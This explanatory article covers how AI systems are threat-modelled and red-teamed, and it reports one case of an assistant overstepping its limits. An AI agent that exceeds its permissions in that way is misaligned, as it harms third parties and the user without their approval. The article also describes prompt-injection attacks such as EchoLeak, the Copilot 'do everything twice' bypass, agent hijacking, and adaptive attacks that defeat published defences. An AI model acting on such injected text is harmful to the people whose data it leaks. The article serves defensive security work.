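# How security analysis of AI is organised in engineering teams, firms and governments

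## What is protected, from whom, and who does the analysis

Security analysis of AI means finding out what an attacker could do to or through an AI system, how likely and how harmful that is, and what to do about it. It grew out of computer security and takes most of its vocabulary from there. Engineers carry it out for a single product, firms for everything they build, buy or run, and governments for the models and companies whose failure would harm other people. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a free guide from a foundation that publishes advice on software security, defines security as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. In this definition, modification includes manipulating a model so that it behaves in unwanted ways.

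### The basic terms

A firm might give its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming e-mail, looks things up in company files and writes a weekly report. The assistant runs on a large language model, which the firm rents from a supplier. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next.

An asset is anything worth protecting. Here the assets include the mail, the files, the accuracy of the report and the assistant's ability to act, for instance by sending a message in an employee's name. A threat is anything that could harm an asset, such as a competitor who wants the sales forecast and can reach the assistant by writing to the firm. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat cause harm. Here, the model may follow instructions in a stranger's e-mail as if they came from the employee. A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits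 an attack, such as a rule that a person must approve every outgoing message.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures risk by how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. It sets no acceptable level of risk, because that depends on how the system is used. An assistant whose model is easy to mislead carries little risk if it reads only public newsletters, but a great deal if it is connected to the board's mailbox.

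The OWASP contributors credit the programmer Simon Willison with a short test for data leaks. An attacker needs three things: a way to get text in front of the model, a model with access to sensitive data, and a way for the system to send data out. The e-mail assistant may well meet all three conditions on its first day. Longer catalogues of threats and checklists such as STRIDE help engineers find less obvious cases.

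### How attackers go after AI systems

Prompt injection is the main danger to the e-mail assistant. An attacker puts instructions in a message, web page or shared file that the model will read, to get the model to follow them.

Other attacks aim at the model itself. An attacker who can alter training data can poison it, so that the model makes mistakes the attacker chose or contains a backdoor that has no visible effect until a particular input triggers it. Someone who can only query the model can sometimes extract training data or the developers' hidden instructions, or learn enough about the model's behaviour to build an imitation. Stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, goes further because the thief can then run the model and practise attacks on it unobserved.

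Attackers can also get in through suppliers, because a tampered model, dataset or software component reaches every customer who installs it. If the AI system is an agent, which takes actions through other software without a person approving each one, an attacker can hijack those actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, describes a case in which a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

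### Why a flaw in a model often has no patch

When ordinary code contains a mistake, someone can usually find the faulty lines and correct them. Early in 2026 a coding error led Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and other office programs, to summarise e-mails labelled confidential. Microsoft dealt with the error through a configuration update, according to Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*.

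SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old, closely resembles prompt injection but has a proper fix. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, such as the surname box, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the surname to the database separately, so it can never run as a command.

A language model has no separate channel of this kind. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that the firm's instructions and the stranger's e-mail enter the model as one run of text. The model only uses that text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers can train the model to give priority to the firm's instructions, mark the e-mail as data, or scan it for suspicious phrases. These measures make a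 successful attack less likely, but the model still has no inherent separation between instructions and data, and an attacker can reword a blocked phrase in endless ways.

He advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what they can achieve. While the model processes an outsider's e-mail, it should have no more privileges than the outsider would. If the remaining risk is too high for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

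The OWASP AI Exchange notes that testing a model shows how it behaved on the chosen inputs but does not prove it correct. A new model version, a reworded prompt or an extra tool can invalidate the earlier results.

In 2025 researchers at the security firm Aim Security showed that one e-mail could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak company data without the victim clicking on anything. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral named after the flaw, describes a chain of bypasses, one of which evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts. Microsoft first tried to block the attack's pathways across the affected programs. Kundu reports in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that this failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and had so many points of entry.

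Researchers found more ways to attack Copilot after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. In the consumer version, a safeguard against leaks covered only the first request, so researchers got around it by telling the assistant to do everything twice. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) traces the flaw to the same confusion of instructions and data. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, an attack in August 2026 used malicious links and the assistant's stored memory, and Microsoft patched that too. In December, Fadilpašić (2026) reported three more methods that need no click in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. The patches blocked particular attacks but did not remove the underlying cause. It is harder to judge from these cases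 how much damage such attacks do, since nobody had reported a criminal use of EchoLeak by the time Microsoft fixed it.

### What "AI security" has come to mean

Ten years ago, security analysis of AI mostly meant fooling classifiers and preventing others from doing so. For example, researchers altered images so that a vision system mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Models were small parts of larger products, and fooling one usually disrupted a single task. This changed with GPT-3, a general-purpose language model released in 2020, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda by staff of the research institute RAND, the AI security firm Irregular and others. Model weights came to represent billions of dollars of research and became a target for foreign intelligence services. Developers then connected models to tools and infrastructure,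 and security analysts also had to work out how to contain agents that might themselves act harmfully.

Gekker and colleagues adopt a broad definition that covers protecting model weights, testing whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, using AI in defence, and containing agents. People often confuse three different tasks that fall within this definition or close to it.

Securing AI systems means protecting the e-mail assistant and its model from attack. Even a firm that owns no AI has to defend against attackers who use it, because criminals can use a model to write convincing phishing mail or to find holes in the firm's website. AI safety is broader still and need not involve an attacker. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) describes it as helping ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and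 in line with human values.

In practice the three overlap. A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model to attack others, so one organisation's failure to secure an AI system can leave others with attacks to defend against. Chang and colleagues describe an attacker who uses one prompt injection both to get past content filters and to steal training data. Accidents can also overlap with security problems. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. The assistant made an unauthorised change to a company's records without any attacker being involved, and tighter permissions would have limited what it could do, just as they would limit a hijacked agent.

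Specialists disagree on whether AI security is a new discipline. The six agencies want organisations to handle AI within their existing cyber security frameworks because they regard AI systems as IT systems. Gekker and colleagues think AI security is more than an extension of cyber security, though they too would adapt existing methods before inventing new ones. The agencies' advice is enough for the firm with the e-mail assistant to start with, because most of the controls it needs are familiar. The OWASP contributors observe the same of organisations that do not train their own models. A company protecting valuable model weights from a foreign state has more new problems to solve.

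### Three levels, and how results pass between them

| Level | Question | Who answers it | Resulting document | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | What could an attacker do to or through this product, and which defence comes first? | Its engineers, with security specialists | A threat model, and a ticket for each weakness | The team that owns the affected part |
| A firm | Which risks, across everything we build, buy and run, deserve money and staff? | The head of security, with legal, purchasing and product managers | A risk register and a security policy | Executives, product teams and buyers |
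| A government | Which models and companies could harm others if they fail, and what should we ask of them? | Cyber agencies, model-testing bodies, regulators and legislators | Warnings, guidance, test reports and laws | Firms, public agencies and operators of infrastructure |

Responsibility also depends on where the parts of a system come from. The supplier of the e-mail assistant's model runs the model and has to protect its weights. The firm is still responsible for the prompts, the files it connects, the assistant's permissions and the monitoring. If the firm ran a downloaded model on its own machines, it would also have to check the model file and keep its servers patched. OWASP therefore recommends naming an owner for each component instead of a single owner for "the AI".

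EchoLeak shows how a finding moves from engineers to government agencies. Aim Security reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft's Security Response Center in January 2025, and at that stage it was a matter for engineers, who had one weakness in one product to fix. They had a fix ready by April, but further vulnerabilities appeared in May and delayed it. On 11 June the flaw became public under a CVE number, the standard identifier for a vulnerability. The GCVE (2025) database entry shows how outsiders then added their own judgements to Microsoft's. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10. NIST gave it 7.5, assuming that the harm stayed within Copilot and that an attacker could read data but not alter it. On 14 June CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, recorded that it knew of no exploitation but that attackers could automate the attack.

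The general lesson took longer to reach government advice. David C's article appeared in December 2025, and on 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) told subscribers to its security advisories about the six agencies' guidance. The agencies warn that phishing e-mails can carry prompts that lead AI agents that monitor e-mail to download malware. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk tasks.

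Warnings about a single flaw can come faster, but not always before attackers exploit it. Attackers exploited a critical bug in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, within 20 hours of its disclosure in March 2026, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*. The security company Sysdig recorded attempts on 18 March, and CISA added the bug to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March.

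Requirements pass in the other direction. Suppose the firm runs its assistant on behalf of a US federal agency. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 obliges agencies to protect their information systems, including those that contractors operate for them, but it doesn't specify any settings. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more specific security controls, such as "least privilege", which means giving each user or program only the access that its task requires. That control is still too general for an engineer to configure directly. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to tailor the catalogue to particular kinds of AI, including language-model assistants. (The name follows an executive order of September 2026 that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage.) NIST was still developing the overlays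 in October 2026, so for now firms do much of the work of turning controls into settings themselves.

The firm's security policy might apply least privilege as a rule that an assistant may see only the data of the employee it serves. The engineer then implements the rule by configuring the assistant to read one mailbox and no other, and by denying it permission to send mail or open web addresses outside the firm. The restriction on web addresses matters as much as the one on mail, because a link can also carry data out, and one step in the EchoLeak chain got around Microsoft's removal of links.

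## Drawing up a threat model for one AI system

A threat model is a written account of a system's assets, likely attackers, routes of attack and planned controls. Whoever draws one up must work out what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* takes these four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of principles by practitioners.

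Engineers usually start by setting a scope and diagramming how data moves through the system. They then mark where trust changes, list assets and attackers, check each part for threats, and assign every threat an owner and a control. Finally, they decide what would make them repeat the exercise.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026) describes a small firm's system that closely resembles the e-mail assistant. The system reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and writes market reports tailored to each customer. It uses Microsoft's Power Platform to pass work between steps and rents its language models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

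### Scope, diagram and trust boundaries

The scope states which parts of the system the team will examine and which it will leave to others. For the report system, the scope could run from the customer's e-mail to the finished report, including the rented model as one component but excluding Microsoft's data centres. The team should write down what it excludes, because the firm still needs some assurance about how Microsoft runs the model.

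The team then draws a data-flow diagram, which has four types of element. External entities are people or systems outside the one being modelled, such as customers. Processes act on data, data stores keep it, and data flows are the arrows that show where it moves. The report system has 2 external entities, 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues count three components that use language models, but they analyse four processes as AI-assisted. These read the PDFs, process the e-mails, prepare customer records and generate the reports.

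The OWASP AI Exchange recommends drawing the flow of instructions and actions as well as the flow of data. The diagram of the report system should therefore mark each attachment as a possible source of instructions. The Exchange also recommends listing the model, prompts, document sources and tools involved at each step, with an owner or supplier for each.

A trust boundary is a line on the diagram where data passes between parties or components that should not automatically trust each other. In the report system, one boundary lies where customers' mail enters, another where text goes to the rented model, and a third where the report leaves. The label "validated emails" on one arrow could mislead the engineers, because validation here includes checks such as looking for duplicates, which would not remove an instruction hidden in the text. If they treated everything after that step as safe,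 they would overlook attacks on every later model that reads the same text.

A written description should go with the diagram. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite research by Mbaka and others, who found that descriptions of the system and its threats were sometimes more useful than diagrams for checking whether an analysis was complete.

### Assets and attackers

The assets in the report system include the customer records, the accuracy of the reports, the permissions of each process and the firm's budget for model calls, since a long PDF costs money to process.

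Anyone who knows the firm's address can send it a PDF, so the list of possible attackers is long. Engineers can shorten it by considering what each attacker would gain. A customer might want a competitor's figures, and a competitor of the firm might want its reports to be wrong. OWASP gives the example of a patient who photographs a skin problem for an AI diagnosis. The patient normally gains nothing by fooling the model, but might fake a reaction to a restaurant's food to claim compensation. A spammer, by contrast, profits every time a message gets past the filter.

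### Going through the elements with STRIDE

The next step is to search for threats, and the most common aid for this is STRIDE, whose letters stand for six kinds of threat. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it in 1999, and Microsoft popularised it.

| Category | What the attacker does | Example in the report system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as someone else | Sends an e-mail in a customer's name |
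| Tampering | Changes data or code | Alters a customer record before the model reads it |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove | Orders a report, then denies it, and the logs cannot settle the matter |
| Information disclosure | Obtains data without permission | Receives a report that contains another customer's figures |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | Sends huge PDFs that keep the model busy |
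| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights beyond their own | Uses an e-mail to make the report generator read every customer's records |

The team considers which categories apply to each element. With 46 elements and six categories, the report system would give 276 combinations. STRIDE therefore comes with a table that matches types of element to likely threats, such as data stores to information disclosure. Some drawing tools, such as OWASP Threat Dragon, do this matching automatically. Threat Dragon suggests stock threats based on the type of element and the trust boundaries a flow crosses, as *ThreatForest* (2026) explains.

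For a serious threat, the team can also draw an attack tree, which breaks an attacker's goal into smaller ones. Suppose the goal is to obtain another customer's figures. One branch consists of the three conditions in Simon Willison's test for data leaks: the attacker's text reaches the model, the model can read the other customer's records, and the report goes to the attacker. All three are necessary, so removing any one blocks this route. Other branches, such as stealing an employee's password, are alternative routes to the same goal, and each needs its own control.

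STRIDE had weaknesses before language models arrived. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Scandariato and others, which found that the method was relatively slow and that analysts using it tended to miss threats.

Threat modelling is harder for learned systems. According to Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, it was developed for software with known code paths and predictable inputs and outputs. An engineer can show that a database rejects a forbidden request, but a language model may ignore an injected instruction in one test and follow it in the next, so tests can only estimate how often an attack succeeds. *STRIDE-AI*, which adapts STRIDE's six categories to generative AI, reports a fall in successful attacks on one chatbot from 80% to 15%. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would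 still succeed at least once about 80% of the time.

Agents are also hard to place on the diagram. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from the security testing firm Bishop Fox, points out that an agent is a process but can also act as a data store, a data flow and an actor. An agent may be a trusted insider to one process and a possible attacker to another. The article presents MAESTRO, a framework that the AI researcher Ken Huang designed for systems with several agents, and predicts that most teams will use it alongside STRIDE.

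An analyst can still file most attacks on AI under one of the six headings. Prompt injection against the report generator might count as tampering, information disclosure or elevation of privilege, depending on its effect. But the headings describe effects, so an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection will not learn of it from them. Catalogues of known attacks help fill this gap.

### What MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists add

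MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups attacks by tactic, which is the attacker's aim at a given stage, and then by technique, which is the method used. Version 2026.05, released on 27 May 2026, has 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026), up from 66 techniques in the September 2025 version (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). In August 2026 EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gave a figure of 170, probably because it included sub-techniques, which are narrower variants. MITRE now releases a new version of ATLAS every month, so a threat model should record which version it uses.

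The ATLAS catalogue helps a team follow an attack through several stages. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, lists direct, indirect and triggered injection among the ATLAS entries, along with the poisoning of an agent's tools and context, including its memory. If the report system saves text from e-mails in customer records, an instruction in January's PDF could reappear when a model prepares those records for February's report. A team that checked e-mails only on arrival would miss this.

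ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. The grade "feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. A small firm can use it to deal with established attacks first.

ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of cyberattacks, is still needed alongside ATLAS because the report system has accounts, cloud storage and web dashboards that an attacker can break into without attacking a model. The October 2026 version of ATT&CK has 227 techniques for business networks alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

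OWASP's best-known list, the GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), is much shorter. It appeared on 3 August and ranks the main risks to applications built on language models. Prompt injection is still first and sensitive information disclosure second. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, rose from sixth to third.

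The contributors compared their rankings with thousands of recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if criminals seldom tried it. The case for including excessive agency is firmer. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the agent-security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly.

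A top ten list cannot replace a full search for threats. The OWASP AI Exchange describes the list as a quick way to raise awareness and notes that it is deliberately incomplete. OWASP publishes a separate top ten for agents and a verification standard, AISVS, for audits. A team can use the AI Exchange's decision tree to identify the threats it needs to consider based on the system's design, including who trains the model, who runs it, whether the system adds documents to the prompt, and whether the model can trigger actions.

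Chang and colleagues rated these catalogues in December 2025 and found gaps in all of them. They judged that ATLAS and OWASP both covered supply chains only partly, and that ATLAS did not cover systems with several agents or tools. Cisco was promoting its own framework, which received full marks in every row of the comparison. MITRE had already added its first techniques for agents to ATLAS in September 2025. Cunningham and Dotter report that a joint project with industry, which finished its latest phase in April 2026, helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS and widened its coverage of agents and language models. NIST is also revising its own classification of attacks, and on 9 November 2026 it published a draft that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

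### Three methods tried on one system

Several researchers have combined diagrams and catalogues into methods designed for AI, but few have tried them on working systems. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the literature in June 2025 and found 337 papers. Eight met their criteria, and only four of those dealt with generative AI. The researchers chose three methods and applied them to the report system.

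The AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) framework divides assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats and possible countermeasures for each. ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds prompts, trained models and other AI assets to the data-flow diagram, and its software draws on ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange.

The researchers limited their analysis to the four AI-assisted processes and the data flowing into and out of them. They then compared the threats they found with OWASP's 2025 list. One category, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, did not apply to this system. The table also shows each category's place in the 2026 list, taken from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

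| OWASP category in 2025 | Meaning | Place in 2026 | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | A model, library or service from outside is flawed or tampered with | 4 | No | No | No |
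| Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data or the model | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 10 | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | The system can do more than its task requires | 3 | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | The developers' hidden instructions get out | Not listed under this name | No | No | No |
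| Vector and embedding weaknesses | An attacker exploits the index used to find documents | 9 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | False but credible output leads to a bad decision | 7 | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Excessive use runs up costs or blocks the service | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AIaaS covered three of the nine applicable categories, and the other two methods covered four each. All three together would still have covered only four, because their gaps were largely the same. The most striking omission is prompt injection, which AIaaS missed even though an outsider's PDF is the obvious way into this system. AIaaS draws on STRIDE and on older attacks against machine learning, such as reconstructing training data.

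The researchers also located the same threat in different parts of the system depending on the method. With AIaaS, they linked information disclosure to all four processes. With ADMIn, they linked it to three outgoing flows: attachment metadata, processed e-mails and customer reports. With ThreatFinderAI, they linked it to all four processes and the three flows. With every method, they found that an attacker could overload the PDF reader and the report generator, because both depend on resource-intensive model calls and outside input.

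ThreatFinderAI's gaps show that a good catalogue is not enough to find every relevant threat. ATLAS includes supply-chain compromise among its techniques, yet the method produced no supply-chain threat for a system that depends on Microsoft for its models and workflow software. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that none of the three methods can diagram components such as outside libraries or container images, which are packages often used to deliver software. An analyst who goes through a diagram element by element is unlikely to find a threat to something missing from it.

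Some of the gaps may come from the study itself. The researchers left a category blank when a match was unclear, and they excluded processes that don't use AI. Improper output handling happens partly in those processes, for example when a dashboard displays text that a model wrote. The study also covered only one system, and the search predates the newest methods for agents. The results are good evidence that a method designed for AI can miss important threats, but weak evidence for ranking the three methods.

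### What the developers said

Seven members of the firm's development team read a report on the results and rated each method on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven measures, including the effort of regular use. ADMIn scored lower than the others on most practical measures. The researchers suggest this was partly because one of its three starting points, attacks on the model, has little relevance to a firm that rents its models.

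The developers most valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoning and data leaks. One wrote about leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own." All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve human behaviour, such as employees trusting a false report.

To adopt any of the methods, the developers wanted templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a link to their existing ticketing system. One thought the link alone "would make a huge difference." None of the seven had used the methods, so they based their scores on how the methods looked in a report. ThreatFinderAI's advantage on effort might shrink once a team had to learn its notation.

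### From a threat to a ticket

A threat needs an owner and a control before it can become a ticket. A ticket for the report system might describe a customer who sends a PDF with hidden instructions to include another customer's sales. The engineer in charge of report generation would own the ticket. As a control, ordinary code could look up the customer's account and pass only that customer's records to the model. The engineer could close the ticket once a test PDF with instructions to include another customer's data produces a report that contains none of that data.

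This control works even if the model follows instructions in the PDF. OWASP advises against relying on a language model for access control, so a prompt instruction not to reveal other customers' data should not be the only safeguard.

The owner can also avoid a risk, for instance by refusing attachments, or transfer part of it through insurance or outsourcing. Accepting a risk is reasonable when a control would cost more than the likely harm, provided that a named person with the authority to accept it does so. When a supplier controls the vulnerable part, someone at the firm must still get evidence that the supplier protects it. Teams then test the controls and rank the remaining weaknesses, often with a red team's help.

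Because small changes can invalidate earlier test results, OWASP guidance recommends keeping version records of the model, prompts, document sources, tools and policies together and testing again after a change. A team can list in the threat model which changes call for new tests or a review. For the report system, a new model version might require repeating the tests, while permission to send e-mail would require reviewing the diagram, since e-mail is another way for data to leave the system.

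Agents need additional safeguards because an agent with many tools can combine them in more ways than anyone can list in advance. The team can instead list what each tool can read, change or send, limit those permissions, and monitor what the agent does in use.

### Choosing a method by cost and coverage

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues recorded opinions about effort but did not report hours, so any comparison of effort has to rest on what each method requires. STRIDE needs only a diagram and people who know the system, but it relies heavily on their expertise. AIaaS and ADMIn provide more guidance on AI but have no software to speed up the work. ThreatFinderAI has software, but the researchers had to redraw the system in its notation and translate the results back, which they found fairly easy.

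The OWASP decision tree is free and may be the cheapest way to close the gaps found in the study. Its questions about suppliers, actions, text output and system prompts touch on four of the five categories that all three methods missed. It does not address the fifth, misinformation, because it deals with manipulation by attackers rather than ordinary errors. It also covers only threats specific to AI. A small firm could therefore use STRIDE on the whole diagram and the decision tree on the parts that involve a model, then read through the current top ten to check for omissions. Nobody tested that combination on the report system, and the top ten would be a lenient test of it because OWASP wrote both the list and the tree.

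Firms can also have a language model write the first draft, since expertise is scarce. Grofsky (2025) cites a survey in which only 10% of IT leaders felt confident that their threat modelling covered most of their applications. He built AegisShield, a tool that generates STRIDE threats automatically, and compared more than 8,000 of them with 243 threats from 15 published case studies. The generated threats were similar in meaning to the experts', and the tool matched 85.4% of threats to techniques in ATT&CK. These results show that the tool can write plausible threats in standard terms, but not how many real weaknesses it would miss in a new system, so an engineer who knows the system still has to check the draft against the diagram.

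### Telling a useful threat model from a filled-in form

A useful threat model describes one system. An engineer can act on "a PDF from a customer can change which records the report generator reads" because it identifies the attacker's way in and the harm, whereas "Prompt injection: high risk" could appear in any firm's document. A diagram with a single box labelled "AI" is also too general, because it leaves out the prompts, tools and suppliers where many of the threats arise.

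A threat model also rules out threats that don't matter for the system. OWASP contributors describe having seen protections against such threats, such as guarding training data from reconstruction when the data is not sensitive. Similarly, if a firm's only worry is a data leak and its system has no way to send data to an attacker, prompt injection remains a theoretical threat for that purpose. A good threat model records the reason for each exclusion, so that readers can tell it from an oversight. A threat model produced by just filling in a form has an entry of about the same length for every category and excludes nothing.

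A shared vocabulary can help, and Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends ATLAS because teams without one often overlook risks or treat security as a "checkbox exercise." But a team can still tick off ATLAS techniques without thinking about its own system. A reader can check for this by tracing one threat to a ticket, an owner and a test result. If the analysis also led to no change in permissions, data flows or design decisions, and nobody has formally accepted the remaining risks, it has probably had little effect on security.

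The quickest way to check whether a threat model is current is to look at its date. If the team has since changed the AI model or connected a new tool, and nobody has reviewed the diagram, the threat model describes a system that the firm no longer runs.

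## Testing the system and ranking what is found

To find out which of the attacks in a threat model work, a firm needs a red team, meaning people or programs that attack a system with its owner's permission. Red teams often find more weaknesses than engineers can fix at once, so someone has to decide which to fix first.

### Specifying a red-team exercise

The firm and the red team should agree on terms before the first attack. "We found nothing serious" means little to a reader who does not know what the testers tried, how long they spent and how much access they had. For the report system, which turns customers' e-mails and PDFs into market reports, the terms could look like this:

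| Term | Entry for the report system |
|---|---|
| Target | A copy of the live system with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions, filled with invented customer records |
| Attacker's knowledge | The testers have a customer account, the hidden prompts and a description of the defences |
| Budget | Two testers for ten working days, and up to 3,000 PDFs |
| Rules | No attacks on Microsoft's own services or on employees; the testers stop and call a named engineer if they reach real data |
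| Success criterion | A report that reaches the testers contains a figure from another customer's record |
| Report | Every attempt, including failures, with the success rate, the steps to repeat each finding and a proposed control |

The invented records keep real customers' data out of the test and make the results easy to score. If each record contains a figure that appears nowhere else, ordinary code can search the finished reports for it, and nobody has to argue about whether a leak took place.

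Testers who have two weeks and are not given the hidden prompts would spend much of that time extracting them. Firms may hesitate to hand the prompts over because a real customer would not start with them, but a customer could extract them over several months. A firm that wants to know how far an uninformed outsider would get can run and report a separate test.

Chang and colleagues suggest choosing what to test by starting from an attacker's objective, such as altering the messages between an AI system and its users. The firm then narrows the test according to what it most needs to protect, how much risk it accepts, which threats are common in its industry, its legal obligations and how the system is built.

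The budget determines how strong an attacker the test simulates, and the field has little agreed guidance on this. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted for their agenda ranked specifications for rigorous, "adversary-calibrated" red-teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and they disclose that the recommendation could expand the company's market.

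### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The easiest test is to run a fixed set of known attacks and count how many succeed. Engineers can repeat it after every change to check that a new model version has not reintroduced an old vulnerability. It is a poor measure of security, though, because the attacks were not designed to beat the defence being tested, and developers may have tuned that defence on similar examples. A real attacker sees how the system responds, changes the attempt and tries again. For instance, a fixed set of single requests would not have exposed the Copilot safeguard that failed when researchers asked for everything twice.

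Testing an AI agent only against existing attacks can badly underestimate the risk of hijacking. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent running on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public set of tasks in which an agent encounters malicious instructions while it works. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. After red-teamers developed new attacks aimed at that model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

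In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks got through. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Few criminals would put that much effort into attacking one small firm's report system, but an attacker who finds a way past a widely used defence can reuse it against every firm that relies on it.

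### What a clean test proves

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that attempts are independent of one another. The chance that one attempt fails is 1−*p*, so the chance that all of *k* attempts fail is (1−*p*)^*k*. The attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1−*p*)^*k*.

If all *n* trials fail, a tester can use the same formula to estimate how high the success rate *p* could still be. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which *n* failures in a row would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1−*p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a value close to 3/*n*, so after 300 failed trials, *p* could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

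| Clean trials | Highest plausible *p* | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | about 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To be 95% confident that the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is no more than 5%, the firm would need almost 6,000 trials without a success. That is feasible for a program that sends PDFs automatically, but not for two people who write each one by hand.

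The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is often untrue. When the US institute repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The tasks probably differed. An average of 57% can combine tasks on which the attack nearly always works with others on which it nearly always fails, and repeating the attack raises the success rate little on either kind.

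The tester's side of the calculation has the same problem, because three hundred PDFs that all use one trick with slightly different wording may amount to only a handful of independent trials. The 3/*n* limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If the testers never tried hiding an instruction in an image, their clean run gives no upper limit on how often that attack would succeed.

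Attackers who learn from their failures have a better chance with every attempt, so the formula underestimates their chance of success. But a firm that blocks a customer account after ten suspicious PDFs cuts *k* to ten for that account. Limiting attempts may be easier than lowering *p*, as long as the attacker can't open more accounts.

Failures can also be correlated across customers. If a thousand firms rent the same assistant, an attacker who finds an e-mail that compromises it may get into many of them at once.

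### Severity depends on permissions

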